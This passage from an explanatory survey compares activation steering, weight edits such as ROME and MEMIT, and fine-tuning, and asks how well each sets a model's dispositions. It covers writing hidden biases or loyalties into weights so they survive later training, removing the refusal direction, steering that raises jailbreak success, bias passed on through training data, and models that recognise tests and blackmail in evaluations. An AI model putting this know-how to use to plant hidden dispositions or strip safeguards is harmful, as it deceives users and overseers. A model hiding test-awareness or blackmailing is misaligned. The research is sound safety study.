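Two of the laboratories that did most to develop these methods no longer have a complete account of how a model works as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favor of problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and tracing the causes of past incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more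 problems without writing their reasoning down, so their written reasoning reveals less.

Steering doesn't require a complete map of the model's internals. The difference-of-means method subtracts the mean activations on one set of texts from those on another, and the resulting vector can work even if no one understands the later layers. Without a complete map, though, developers can't reliably predict what else the vector will change. For now, they have to test for side effects, and they will find only the ones they test for.

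Some recent work translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must have captured. The descriptions read as plausible and became more informative during training, although the training doesn't require them to be true or even sensible. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so.

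## Turning a runtime change into a permanent one

Steering lasts only while someone runs the steering code, but a weight edit is saved in the model file and often carries over into versions that other people fine-tune from it. This matters for concerns about hidden influence, because a developer who can write a steering vector into the weights no longer has to control the machine that runs the model. Some runtime changes can be converted into weight edits exactly, while others can be converted only approximately or not at all.

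### Folding a direction into the weights

The feed-forward part of a layer ends with a matrix W, which multiplies a vector z of neuron activations. In many models the layer then adds a fixed vector b, called the bias term, so its contribution to the residual stream is

Wz + b.

If a developer steers just after this layer by adding αv at every token, the stream receives Wz + b + αv. An unsteered model with the bias term b′ = b + αv produces exactly the same numbers, so the steering code is no longer necessary. For example, with the formality vector from before, [0.8, 0, −0.6], a strength of 1 and a bias term of [0.1, 0.3, 0], the new bias term is [0.9, 0.3, −0.6].

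*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant addition cannot be absorbed into the weights. This is true of the weight matrices, because a matrix maps a zero input to zero and so can't add the same vector to every input. Making the addition permanent requires a bias term, which GPT-2 has at this point in the network and Llama models lack.

Removing a direction works differently. The earlier formula, h′ = h − (h · v)v, is the same as

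h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and vvᵀ is the grid of products of v's entries. For the formality vector, the rows of I − vvᵀ are [0.36, 0, 0.48], [0, 1, 0] and [0.48, 0, 0.64]. Multiplying this matrix by the activations [1.0, 2.0, 0.5] gives [0.6, 2.0, 0.8], as the subtraction did.

The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so taking v out of every contribution takes it out of the total. The developer therefore replaces each matrix W that writes to the stream with

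W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

and treats any bias terms the same way. The change has to cover the token vectors, the attention parts and the feed-forward parts, since a single unedited matrix could write the direction back. Arditi and colleagues used this conversion for the refusal direction, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

A third kind of change adds one direction to a layer's output in proportion to the input's component along another direction. If a developer adds a vector u with strength v · z, the output becomes Wz + u(v · z), which is what the matrix W + uvᵀ produces. A rank-one LoRA add-on has the same form. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes such an add-on as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight.

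| Runtime change | Permanent form | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Add αv at every token | b′ = b + αv | Yes, if the layer has a bias term |
| Remove v at every layer and token | W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W for every matrix that writes to the stream | Yes |
| Add u with strength v · z | W′ = W + uvᵀ | Yes, if z is the matrix's own input |
| Add v only above a threshold, or clamp a feature | No equivalent change to one matrix | No |

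The thresholds and clamps in the last row can't be built into a weight matrix, because doubling a matrix's input always doubles its output. A threshold switches abruptly, and a clamp sets a fixed value.

### How far the two kinds of change are interchangeable

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, approached the matter from the other side and worked out when a change to the activations can reproduce what fine-tuning does to the weights. Consider one matrix W with input h. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, which changes its output by (ΔW)h. Steering changes the input by Δh, which changes the output by WΔh. The effects are equal when

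WΔh = (ΔW)h.

A feed-forward part contains several matrices with a nonlinear step between them, so the match between a runtime change and a weight change is only approximate there. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change. For a change of 0.01 those terms are around 0.0001, but for a change of 1 they can be as large as the change itself. The equivalence may therefore break down for large changes, and it would not reliably predict the effect of a push as strong as the one behind Golden Gate Claude.

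Where a model is steered also matters. Steering the input of the feed-forward block can't fully reproduce a change to that block's last matrix, and steering its output misses whatever fine-tuning changed in attention. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output had only 40 to 70 percent of the magnitude of the layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole layer, once the attention and feed-forward outputs have both been added to the residual stream.

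A difference remains even there, because a layer adds its output, F(x), to the vector x it receives. Training the layer's last matrix changes only F(x), while a linear adjustment after the layer acts on the sum x + F(x) and can't treat the two separately.

A one-number example shows the problem. Let F(x) equal x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the layer turns 2 into 4 and −2 into −2. Suppose the developer wants 3 and −1 instead:

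- Fine-tuning can rescale F, which gives x + aF(x). An input of −2 still comes out as −2, whatever a is.
- Steering can rescale the sum, which gives b(x + F(x)). Setting b to 0.5 turns −2 into −1 as desired, but it turns 2 into 2.
- Doubling F and then halving the sum gives both of the desired outputs.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which often leaves room to work around this. Still, training weights and activations together, with a constraint that kept them from learning the same directions, beat either method alone by up to 3.8 percent in some experiments. This suggests the two aren't fully interchangeable, since combining them would otherwise have added little.

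The paper's headline result concerns a small trained adapter placed after every layer:

h′ = h + W₂W₁h.

The matrix W₁ reduces the stream to eight numbers, and W₂ expands them again. Adila and colleagues tested this adapter on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks for commonsense reasoning, two for mathematics and one for long inputs. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning, although they trained only about 0.04 percent as many parameters.

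This is strong evidence that a small change to the activations can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. It is weaker evidence for steering in the sense of the previous section, because the adapter learns from ordinary training examples and responds differently to each input, which makes it closer to LoRA than to a fixed vector. When the researchers instead trained a single constant vector for each layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA also remained competitive. On the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, it scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning while the adapter scored 0.9 below, although LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters. All six benchmarks have correct answers, so none measures a disposition, and the study did not look closely at side effects.

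The adapter is also harder to make permanent than the removal of a direction. It multiplies everything in the stream after a layer, including what the layer passed along unchanged, and the model file has no matrix at that point to merge it into. Anyone who shares the adapted model therefore also has to share the adapter and the software that applies it.

### Editing one fact

ROME, the rank-one method introduced earlier, edits the weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses a running example in which the edit changes the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The key is the set of neuron activations that reach the last feed-forward matrix when the model reads "Space Needle", and the value is that matrix's output.

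To find where such facts are stored, the researchers ran the small model GPT-2 XL on a thousand true statements normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its normal value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Further tests suggested that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers store the facts, so ROME edits one of those parts.

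Let k be the key for the Space Needle, averaged over several texts that end in the name, and m the value that makes the model answer "Paris". The search for m also tries to preserve the model's general idea of what the Space Needle is. The edit is then

W′ = W + uvᵀ, with u = m − Wk and v · k = 1.

Here u is the difference between the value the developer wants, m, and the value the original matrix returns, Wk. For the Space Needle's key k, the edited matrix gives W′k = Wk + u(v · k) = Wk + u = m. For any other key q, the output shifts by (v · q)u.

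Ideally, v · q would be zero for every other subject, but that is impossible when a model knows more subjects than the key has dimensions. ROME instead measures which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text and chooses v to keep its dot product with them small. An edited fact is thus a steering vector u scaled by v · q, so it is added at full strength for the Space Needle and ideally very weakly for anything else.

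In 7,500 tests, GPT-2 XL almost always came to prefer the new, false answer, and it did so for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. The change also affects statements that nobody specified. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Editing thousands of facts

Applied to one fact after another, ROME performs well up to about ten edits and is already deteriorating at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands at once. It begins with a runtime change and then makes it permanent:

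1. For each fact, search for a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer when software adds it to the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Take the lowest layer in a chosen range and change its matrix so that it supplies part of each δ.
3. Recompute the activations, since the change affects everything above it, and repeat with the next layer.

The first step is ordinary steering with a learned vector, δ, applied at only one token. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, edits to layers 3 through 8 then make the change permanent. The edit to layer 3 supplies a sixth of each δ, the edit to layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8, where the edit supplies the rest.

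Each matrix changes by

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are what the matrix still has to add to each value. C represents the keys already in use, with a weight the developer chooses. A larger C preserves old facts better but makes the new ones less accurate. ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows small errors everywhere, so thousands of edits can share the same matrices.

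After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model rated the new answer more probable than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 50.2 percent for ROME at the same scale. When the researchers rephrased the question, MEMIT's figure was 88.6 percent. The side effects were moderate, with accuracy on related facts falling from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. MEMIT also worked on a model with 20 billion weights. Four years later, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of this type.

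### Why a disposition is harder to edit than a fact

A fact about the Space Needle becomes relevant when the name appears, and the name produces the key that the edit responds to. A disposition, such as a tendency to flatter the user, isn't tied to a name. It can show in a reply about poetry, taxes or knee pain, and each reply needs different words, so the edit has no single key to respond to and no single value to return.

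Meng and colleagues limit their claims about MEMIT to statements that connect a subject to an object through a relation, such as the sport an athlete plays. They list mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge among the things it does not cover, and a disposition is closer to procedural knowledge than to a fact about a subject. Inserting thousands of facts that all favor one side wouldn't necessarily create a disposition, because each edit is designed to leave other subjects alone.

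A changed bias term or a removed direction suits dispositions better. Both act at every token whatever the subject, which is why removing one direction could make models stop refusing many kinds of harmful requests. This also makes them hard to limit to particular situations. Making a model favor a company only when the company's interests are at stake would require a change that applies across many subjects but has no effect in most conversations. ROME is too narrow for this, and a constant vector would also act in unrelated conversations.

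### Passing a vector on through training data

Steering one model can also change the weights of another model trained on its output. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) steered a model toward a bias, collected harmless-looking output from it, and trained a second model on that output. The second model took on part of the bias, and its activations shifted in the direction of the original steering vector. The researchers could also recover a close approximation of the vector from the data alone and use it to describe the bias in words. The effect varied considerably between models and between training runs, and biases that took a whole phrase to express transferred more weakly than one-word preferences. Recovery worked only for data produced with this form of steering, so it isn't a general test for hidden biases in training data.

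### Whether edits survive further training

A permanent edit is saved in the model's weights, but later fine-tuning changes those weights and could erase the edit. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, so this could happen without anyone intending it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They inserted facts into models of up to 8 billion weights with MEMIT and two other methods, fine-tuned the models on unrelated question-answering tasks, and checked how many edits still worked.

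Edits generally decayed after fine-tuning, but by very different amounts. Full fine-tuning barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, lowering their success rate from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. In Llama 2, the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits fell from 86 to 23 percent. Edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to place edits where they won't disturb existing knowledge, usually decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite those places because little else depends on them.

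The edits may have decayed because fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing had, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits whose answers were common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while those with rare words, such as the lichen order "Lecanorales", were lost more often. Losing an edit didn't always bring the old answer back. One model edited to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris" said "London" after fine-tuning.

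Someone who suspects an edit could fine-tune the model to remove it, but this did not work reliably in a test on Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Fine-tuning all layers left about 91 percent of the edits working. Fine-tuning only the edited layers left 58 percent, but the model scored 65 percent instead of 81 on the task it was being trained for. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed almost as many edits and hurt task performance less, although the researchers had expected it to preserve the edits.

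The results so far concern facts. For a direction written into the weights, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* reports that fine-tuning can bring back the original behavior without reversing the weight edit, so a model can behave normally again while still containing the edit. Together the two studies suggest that a developer can't rely on an edit to last through other people's training, and that people who train an edited model shouldn't assume they have removed the edit.

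### Whether the maker can take an edit back

Restoring the original file undoes any edit exactly. If u and v were saved, subtracting uvᵀ from the matrix also exactly undoes an edit that added it. Removing a direction is harder to reverse because multiplying by I − vvᵀ deletes whatever the matrix wrote along v, and the deleted part cannot be calculated from the edited matrix alone.

Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested whether an edit can be reversed without a saved copy of the original model. They used ROME or MEMIT to insert a false fact into GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, then used the same method to insert the true one. The model again preferred the true answer in 98.9 to 99.9 percent of cases.

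The rest of the model's behavior did not fully recover. Its answers to rephrased questions and related facts still differed slightly, and its general ability to predict text changed by a tiny amount. With ROME, 4 edits in 1,000 badly damaged the whole model. The same four facts caused this damage in both models, and all of them concerned places, including one about Chicago's twin cities. The second edit did not repair the damage, and for two of the facts it made the damage worse on average.

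A high score after a reversal can also mislead. Caddeo and colleagues tried the same procedure, fine-tuning only one layer of GPT-J. After the reversal, the model answered 99.3 percent of questions about related subjects correctly, compared with about 83 percent for an unedited GPT-J. These related subjects share the original fact's true answer, so the second round of training probably taught the model to give that answer too readily.

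A developer who has made many edits may want to undo only a few. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a method for reversing chosen edits while leaving the others in place, and tests it on five models of up to 8 billion weights.

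## Precision, reliability and cost compared with fine-tuning

The argument's first premise is that internal edits set a model's dispositions more precisely and with fewer resources than fine-tuning does. On benchmarks with correct answers, a small trained change to the activations performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but such benchmarks don't measure dispositions. In tests of behavior, averaged steering vectors and autoencoder features mostly do worse than LoRA, while the best steering methods, which also need training, do about as well or better.

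### What precision involves

Precision has two parts, which researchers call efficacy (the wanted behavior appears reliably) and specificity (little else changes). Generalization is whether the behavior also appears on inputs unlike those the developer used to build the change. A developer may also want to adjust the behavior's strength and to remove the behavior completely later.

A method can have some of these properties and lack others. Golden Gate Claude was effective and easy to reverse, but it had little specificity. A fully fine-tuned model may show a new behavior on every subject without giving the developer a way to turn it down. Hewitt could set his specially trained vector to any strength, but each strength made the model perform a different task.

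Specificity is hard to establish because the result depends on where researchers look for damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) check general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, behavior closely related to the target, and whether that related behavior holds up under unusual or hostile inputs. They steered chat models of up to 8 billion weights to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering worked, and the models kept their general abilities and still largely refused plainly harmful requests. But they became much easier to jailbreak (trick into harmful answers with prompts designed to get around safeguards), even with steering methods designed to preserve proper refusals.

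Goyal and Daumé's other experiment had a similar outcome. They steered models to follow a user-supplied text when it contradicted the models' memory. For example, a model might remember that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship and be given a text saying that Duke won it. The steered models still answered correctly from memory when there was no text, but they also became more likely to follow irrelevant text. Given a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996, such a model may answer "Kentucky" to the question about 1994. Tests of only efficacy and general abilities would have made both interventions look precise.

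### The case for steering

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering should count as a standard way to adapt a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. They use published results to rate each method on eight criteria. In the table, a plus means that studies commonly show a strength on that criterion, a minus means that they report a limitation, and a zero means that the evidence is mixed or thin.

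| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged vectors | Learned steering | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Computing needs | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data needs | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Combining several changes | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + | + |

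Steering looks far better than full fine-tuning in this comparison, but its lead over LoRA is much smaller. Averaged vectors score higher than LoRA on specificity, data and ease of use, but lower on generalization and on combining changes. Both get a plus for reversibility, while full fine-tuning gets a minus, although a developer who keeps the original model file can go back to it.

The specificity ratings matter most for the premise, but the evidence for them is uneven. Averaged vectors get a plus largely because steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 2 to 4 percent. LoRA gets a zero on the grounds that it adapts a model to whole tasks and doesn't control fine details of behavior, but this describes how LoRA is usually used and doesn't measure its side effects. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

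Goodfire, which was selling the technology, made a stronger claim in November 2024. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* states that feature steering often makes fine-tuning unnecessary and describes it as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". Goodfire argues that fine-tuning takes skill, time and money, and that models pick up accidental patterns from the training data which are hard to trace, whereas changing a feature is as easy as trying a new prompt. A business with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts, or have a service agent offer larger discounts when the model detects anger. The one exception was adding new knowledge, for which Goodfire recommended fine-tuning.

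The post supports this with customer conversations, a sample answer and a chart of reply length at different steering strengths, but it doesn't include a side-by-side test against fine-tuning. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the autoencoder interface the post promoted. This suggests that demand for the product was limited or that Goodfire had found better uses for its time, but it doesn't refute the claim.

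### Twenty-three methods on one test

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one evaluation suite, SteerScope, to compare 19 methods that act on activations, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. On its predecessor, AxBench (2025), prompting outperformed the steering methods of the time, and steering with autoencoder features did worse than simpler steering methods.

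The researchers used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and 500 concepts. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of answers to the same instruction, one that included the concept and one that avoided it. The researchers trained each method on these pairs, except prompting, which used a description of the concept. The changed model then answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the concept appeared. The researchers tried most of the steering methods at 14 different strengths.

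SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy and eleven measure side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, compliance with formatting instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training examples.

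To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

side effect = average of (score before − score after) / range

Measures where a low score is good, such as jailbreak success, have their sign reversed. A fall in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 2, for example, counts as 0.2. An average of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 points out of 100 on every measure, or a loss of 66 points on two measures and none on the rest.

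Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects. The strongest competitor to prompting, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Within each method, stronger steering generally produced more of the concept and more damage. At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved other abilities, but reversing these vectors removed or reversed the gain, so even the improvements came from concepts being entangled.

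The result doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often any method, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, beat the prompt on both counts. Prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8 percent of draws on both models. When the weights favored just a few measures, the figure was still 89 percent on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger one.

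The test has two weaknesses as a measure of precision. First, the judge looked for a mention of the concept, which is much simpler than a disposition. Second, the training instructions asked for answers that related to the concept even at the expense of coherence, so the methods learned to produce somewhat less relevant answers. Goyal and Daumé object to this kind of task for a similar reason. If a model is supposed to bring up a concept where it makes no sense, it is unclear what counts as a side effect.

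### How LoRA and full fine-tuning did

The premise compares internal edits with fine-tuning, so prompting's success doesn't settle it. The clearest numbers for that comparison come from a test on English instructions, covering efficacy and two of the eleven side effects. All scores run from 0 to 2, and the table shows the change from the unmodified model.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
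|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Difference-of-means vectors and autoencoder features, the two techniques people usually have in mind when they call steering surgical, do poorly. On the larger model, the difference-of-means vector produced about half as much of the concept as LoRA and reduced relevance and fluency more. On the smaller model, it produced less than a third as much, with a similar loss of relevance and a far greater loss of fluency. Autoencoder features had even less effect, although all 500 concepts came from the labels of such features,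 so every concept had a matching feature. This is evidence against Goodfire's claim, at least when a developer strengthens one feature at a time.

On the larger model, A-PSR expressed the concept much more strongly than LoRA, with nearly identical losses. On the smaller one, it expressed the concept more strongly but also did more damage, so neither method was clearly better. A-PSR beat full fine-tuning on all three measures in both models, but the ranking of full fine-tuning is much less certain. To save computation, Yang and colleagues trained it on only 20 concepts, and its results cover just 13 of them on the smaller model and 15 on the larger one, compared with 50 for the other methods.

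The comparison also gave LoRA a handicap. The researchers could choose A-PSR's best strength from 14, using the same kind of questions they later scored, while LoRA ran at a single fixed strength. A developer can scale a LoRA add-on too, by computing with

W′ = W + sBA

and choosing s. At s = 0.5 the add-on contributes half as much to the matrix's output. A version of the test with this dial might narrow A-PSR's lead or remove it.

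A-PSR's design helps explain why it does better than an ordinary steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction to flatter the user, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction strongly changed the activations at some tokens and barely changed them at others. An ordinary steering vector also changes the activations at tokens where a prompt would have little effect.

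Their method is therefore a gated vector that learns when to push:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training sets w and b as well as the direction v. The gate opens gradually once the activations pass a threshold, instead of switching fully on. With the formality vector [0.8, 0, −0.6], w = [0, 1, 0], b = −1.5 and α = 1, the gate adds half the vector to activations of [1.0, 2.0, 0.5], giving [1.4, 2.0, 0.2]. A-PSR applies this gated steering at every layer and trains it across all layers together to reproduce the effect of a successful prompt.

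The steering method that rivals LoRA also uses training examples and gradient-based optimization, and it starts from a prompt that already works. Acting on activations doesn't by itself make a method precise. Feng and colleagues' AUSteer improved yes-or-no answers by steering a few well-chosen activation values, but it had practically no effect on either Gemma model in SteerScope.

LoRA also generalized well to other languages. After training on English, it kept 92 percent of its combined effect in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish on the smaller model, the same as A-PSR, while the difference-of-means vector kept 46 percent. On the larger model, LoRA kept 94 percent, A-PSR 96 percent and the difference-of-means vector 88 percent. The concept usually carried over to the other languages, and it was mainly the rest of the answer that got worse. On the smaller model, relevance fell further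 than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect.

### A map of side effects

SteerScope measures damage to general abilities. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes others, using 67 behaviors including conciseness, initiative and recognizing harmful intent. They computed difference-of-means vectors for two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion).

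They first checked whether each vector changed its own behavior in the intended direction. This worked for 52 of the 67 behaviors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. For every vector that worked, they had the model answer 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting table of effects is the slope of one behavior's score as one vector's strength increases.

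Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of usable steering strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors and steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9. Random directions of similar size moved scores by about 0.007 points, so noise doesn't explain the pattern.

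Some of these effects are unsurprising. About 64 percent of the variation in the table follows one pattern, in which the model either elaborates more or becomes terser, and a terse answer has less room for explanations and examples. Still, about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed this pattern.

The results show that a steering vector doesn't normally change just one behavior and leave the others alone. The study doesn't include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning is more precise. A LoRA adapter that teaches a model to be concise would presumably make it explain less too, but how many other behaviors it would change is unknown from this table.

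Developers often compare the directions of two vectors to guess whether steering with one will affect the other's behavior. Ong and colleagues found that this works badly, with the best measure of similarity explaining 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The angle between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly.

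They therefore built a forecast from ordinary, unsteered answers. One part estimates what a vector v will have become several layers later, by multiplying it with a learned matrix P. The other is a linear probe r for the behavior that might change. The prediction is

effect ∝ (Pv) · r.

If P maps the formality vector to [0.5, 0.2, −0.4] and the conciseness probe is [−0.6, 0.5, 0.2], their dot product is −0.28, so steering toward formality should make the model less concise.

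For the 10 percent of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, where it did worse than a baseline based only on which behaviors tend to change regardless of what is steered. A developer can use the forecast to decide what to test first.

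### Effects on safety

Someone who installs a slant or a loyalty in a model may weaken its safeguards without meaning to. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this with difference-of-means vectors in several model families. Depending on the behavior they steered, jailbreak attacks succeeded up to 57 percent more often or up to 50 percent less often. The effect was larger for simple attacks that wrap a request in a standard template.

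Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of activation space that handles refusals. If they are right, developers could easily check a new vector before using it by measuring how much it points along the refusal direction. But Ong and colleagues found no positive relation between that overlap and the measured change in refusals. The two findings may be compatible, since resistance to jailbreaks differs from ordinary refusal and the part of activation space that handles refusals contains more than one direction. A vector that barely overlaps with the refusal direction still needs a safety test.

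Steering toward a concept with no obvious moral content can also make a model behave better or worse. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a program or a human would evaluate the answer. Steering toward the automated grader made the model behave worse in two fictional tests, one about murder and one about corporate espionage, and steering toward the human evaluator made it behave better. In a third test, about blackmail, the only effect was a slight improvement from steering toward the automated grader.

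These effects are a risk for a developer who wants to hide a disposition, because weakened safeguards could draw attention during routine testing. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk. Heyman and Vandeputte cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary tasks accidentally overrode safety training.

### When an irrelevant vector works just as well

The standard way to test whether a steering vector's meaning caused a change in a model's behavior is to steer with an unrelated vector of similar size. If the unrelated vector has less effect, the meaning probably mattered.

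The Model Transparency Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a case in which this check failed. The team repeated Anthropic's method for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, using the large open-weight model GLM-5 and the blackmail scenario described earlier. It made the purpose-built vectors by contrasting descriptions of a test with descriptions of real use. For the control vectors, it contrasted sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and one about placing it on the top shelf.

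In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-written news summary of the institute's post, Smith reports that the bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a purpose-built one. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led the model to say it was in a test and refrain. The effects didn't grow steadily with steering strength. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behavior during tests, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on such results.

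This seems to conflict with the side-effect study, where random directions had almost no effect. A random direction may overlap little with the directions the model uses in its computations, while a difference between two meaningful sentences overlaps more. The two shelf sentences may also differ in ways nobody noticed. Other differences between the studies, such as steering every layer of GLM-5 at once, could matter too.

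A steering vector's name, like a feature's label, is weak evidence of what it does. Someone who builds a vector for loyalty to a company and then sees the model favor that company would need to try several unrelated vectors before concluding that loyalty was responsible. An auditor who steers along a suspected direction to find out whether a model has a hidden disposition would need to do the same.

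### What each method costs

A prompt is still the least demanding way to change a model, since it needs no examples or training. Among the internal methods, difference of means requires the least computation. In SteerScope, building one vector meant running the model once on each of 144 short texts. Training a LoRA add-on took 24 passes over the 72 texts that contained the concept, or 1,728 runs, each with extra computation to work out how the weights should change. Both amounts are small, but LoRA took 12 times as many runs. Full fine-tuning took so much computation that Yang and colleagues limited it to 20 concepts.

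The best steering method, A-PSR, did have an advantage when training examples, rather than computation, were scarce. The researchers repeated the training with only 24 labeled texts per concept and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of concept, relevance and fluency, which is zero if any of the three is missing. On the larger model, A-PSR gained 0.91 points, full fine-tuning 0.32, difference of means 0.21 and LoRA 0.09. On the smaller one, A-PSR gained 0.63, LoRA 0.39, full fine-tuning 0.37 and difference of means 0.03. However, A-PSR was also trained to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, and that instruction alone gained more, 1.06 points on the larger model and 0.79 on the smaller.

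A steering vector built from a handful of example pairs can work but may be unreliable. Ostermann and colleagues cite an estimate that a vector needs about 80 to 100 pairs before the choice of examples stops mattering much. Language models can write these pairs, as they did for SteerScope, so even this many take little effort to produce. Autoencoder features need no examples once the autoencoder exists, but training one can take billions of recorded activations. Other people have already trained and published autoencoders for some open-weight models.

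Steering has a clearer advantage in speed. A developer can alter α between one reply and the next. Changing the scale of a LoRA add-on is just as quick if it is still separate from the model's weights, but changing the behavior itself requires another round of training. This speed matters more to a developer who is experimenting or wants many variants than to one who wants a single lasting disposition.

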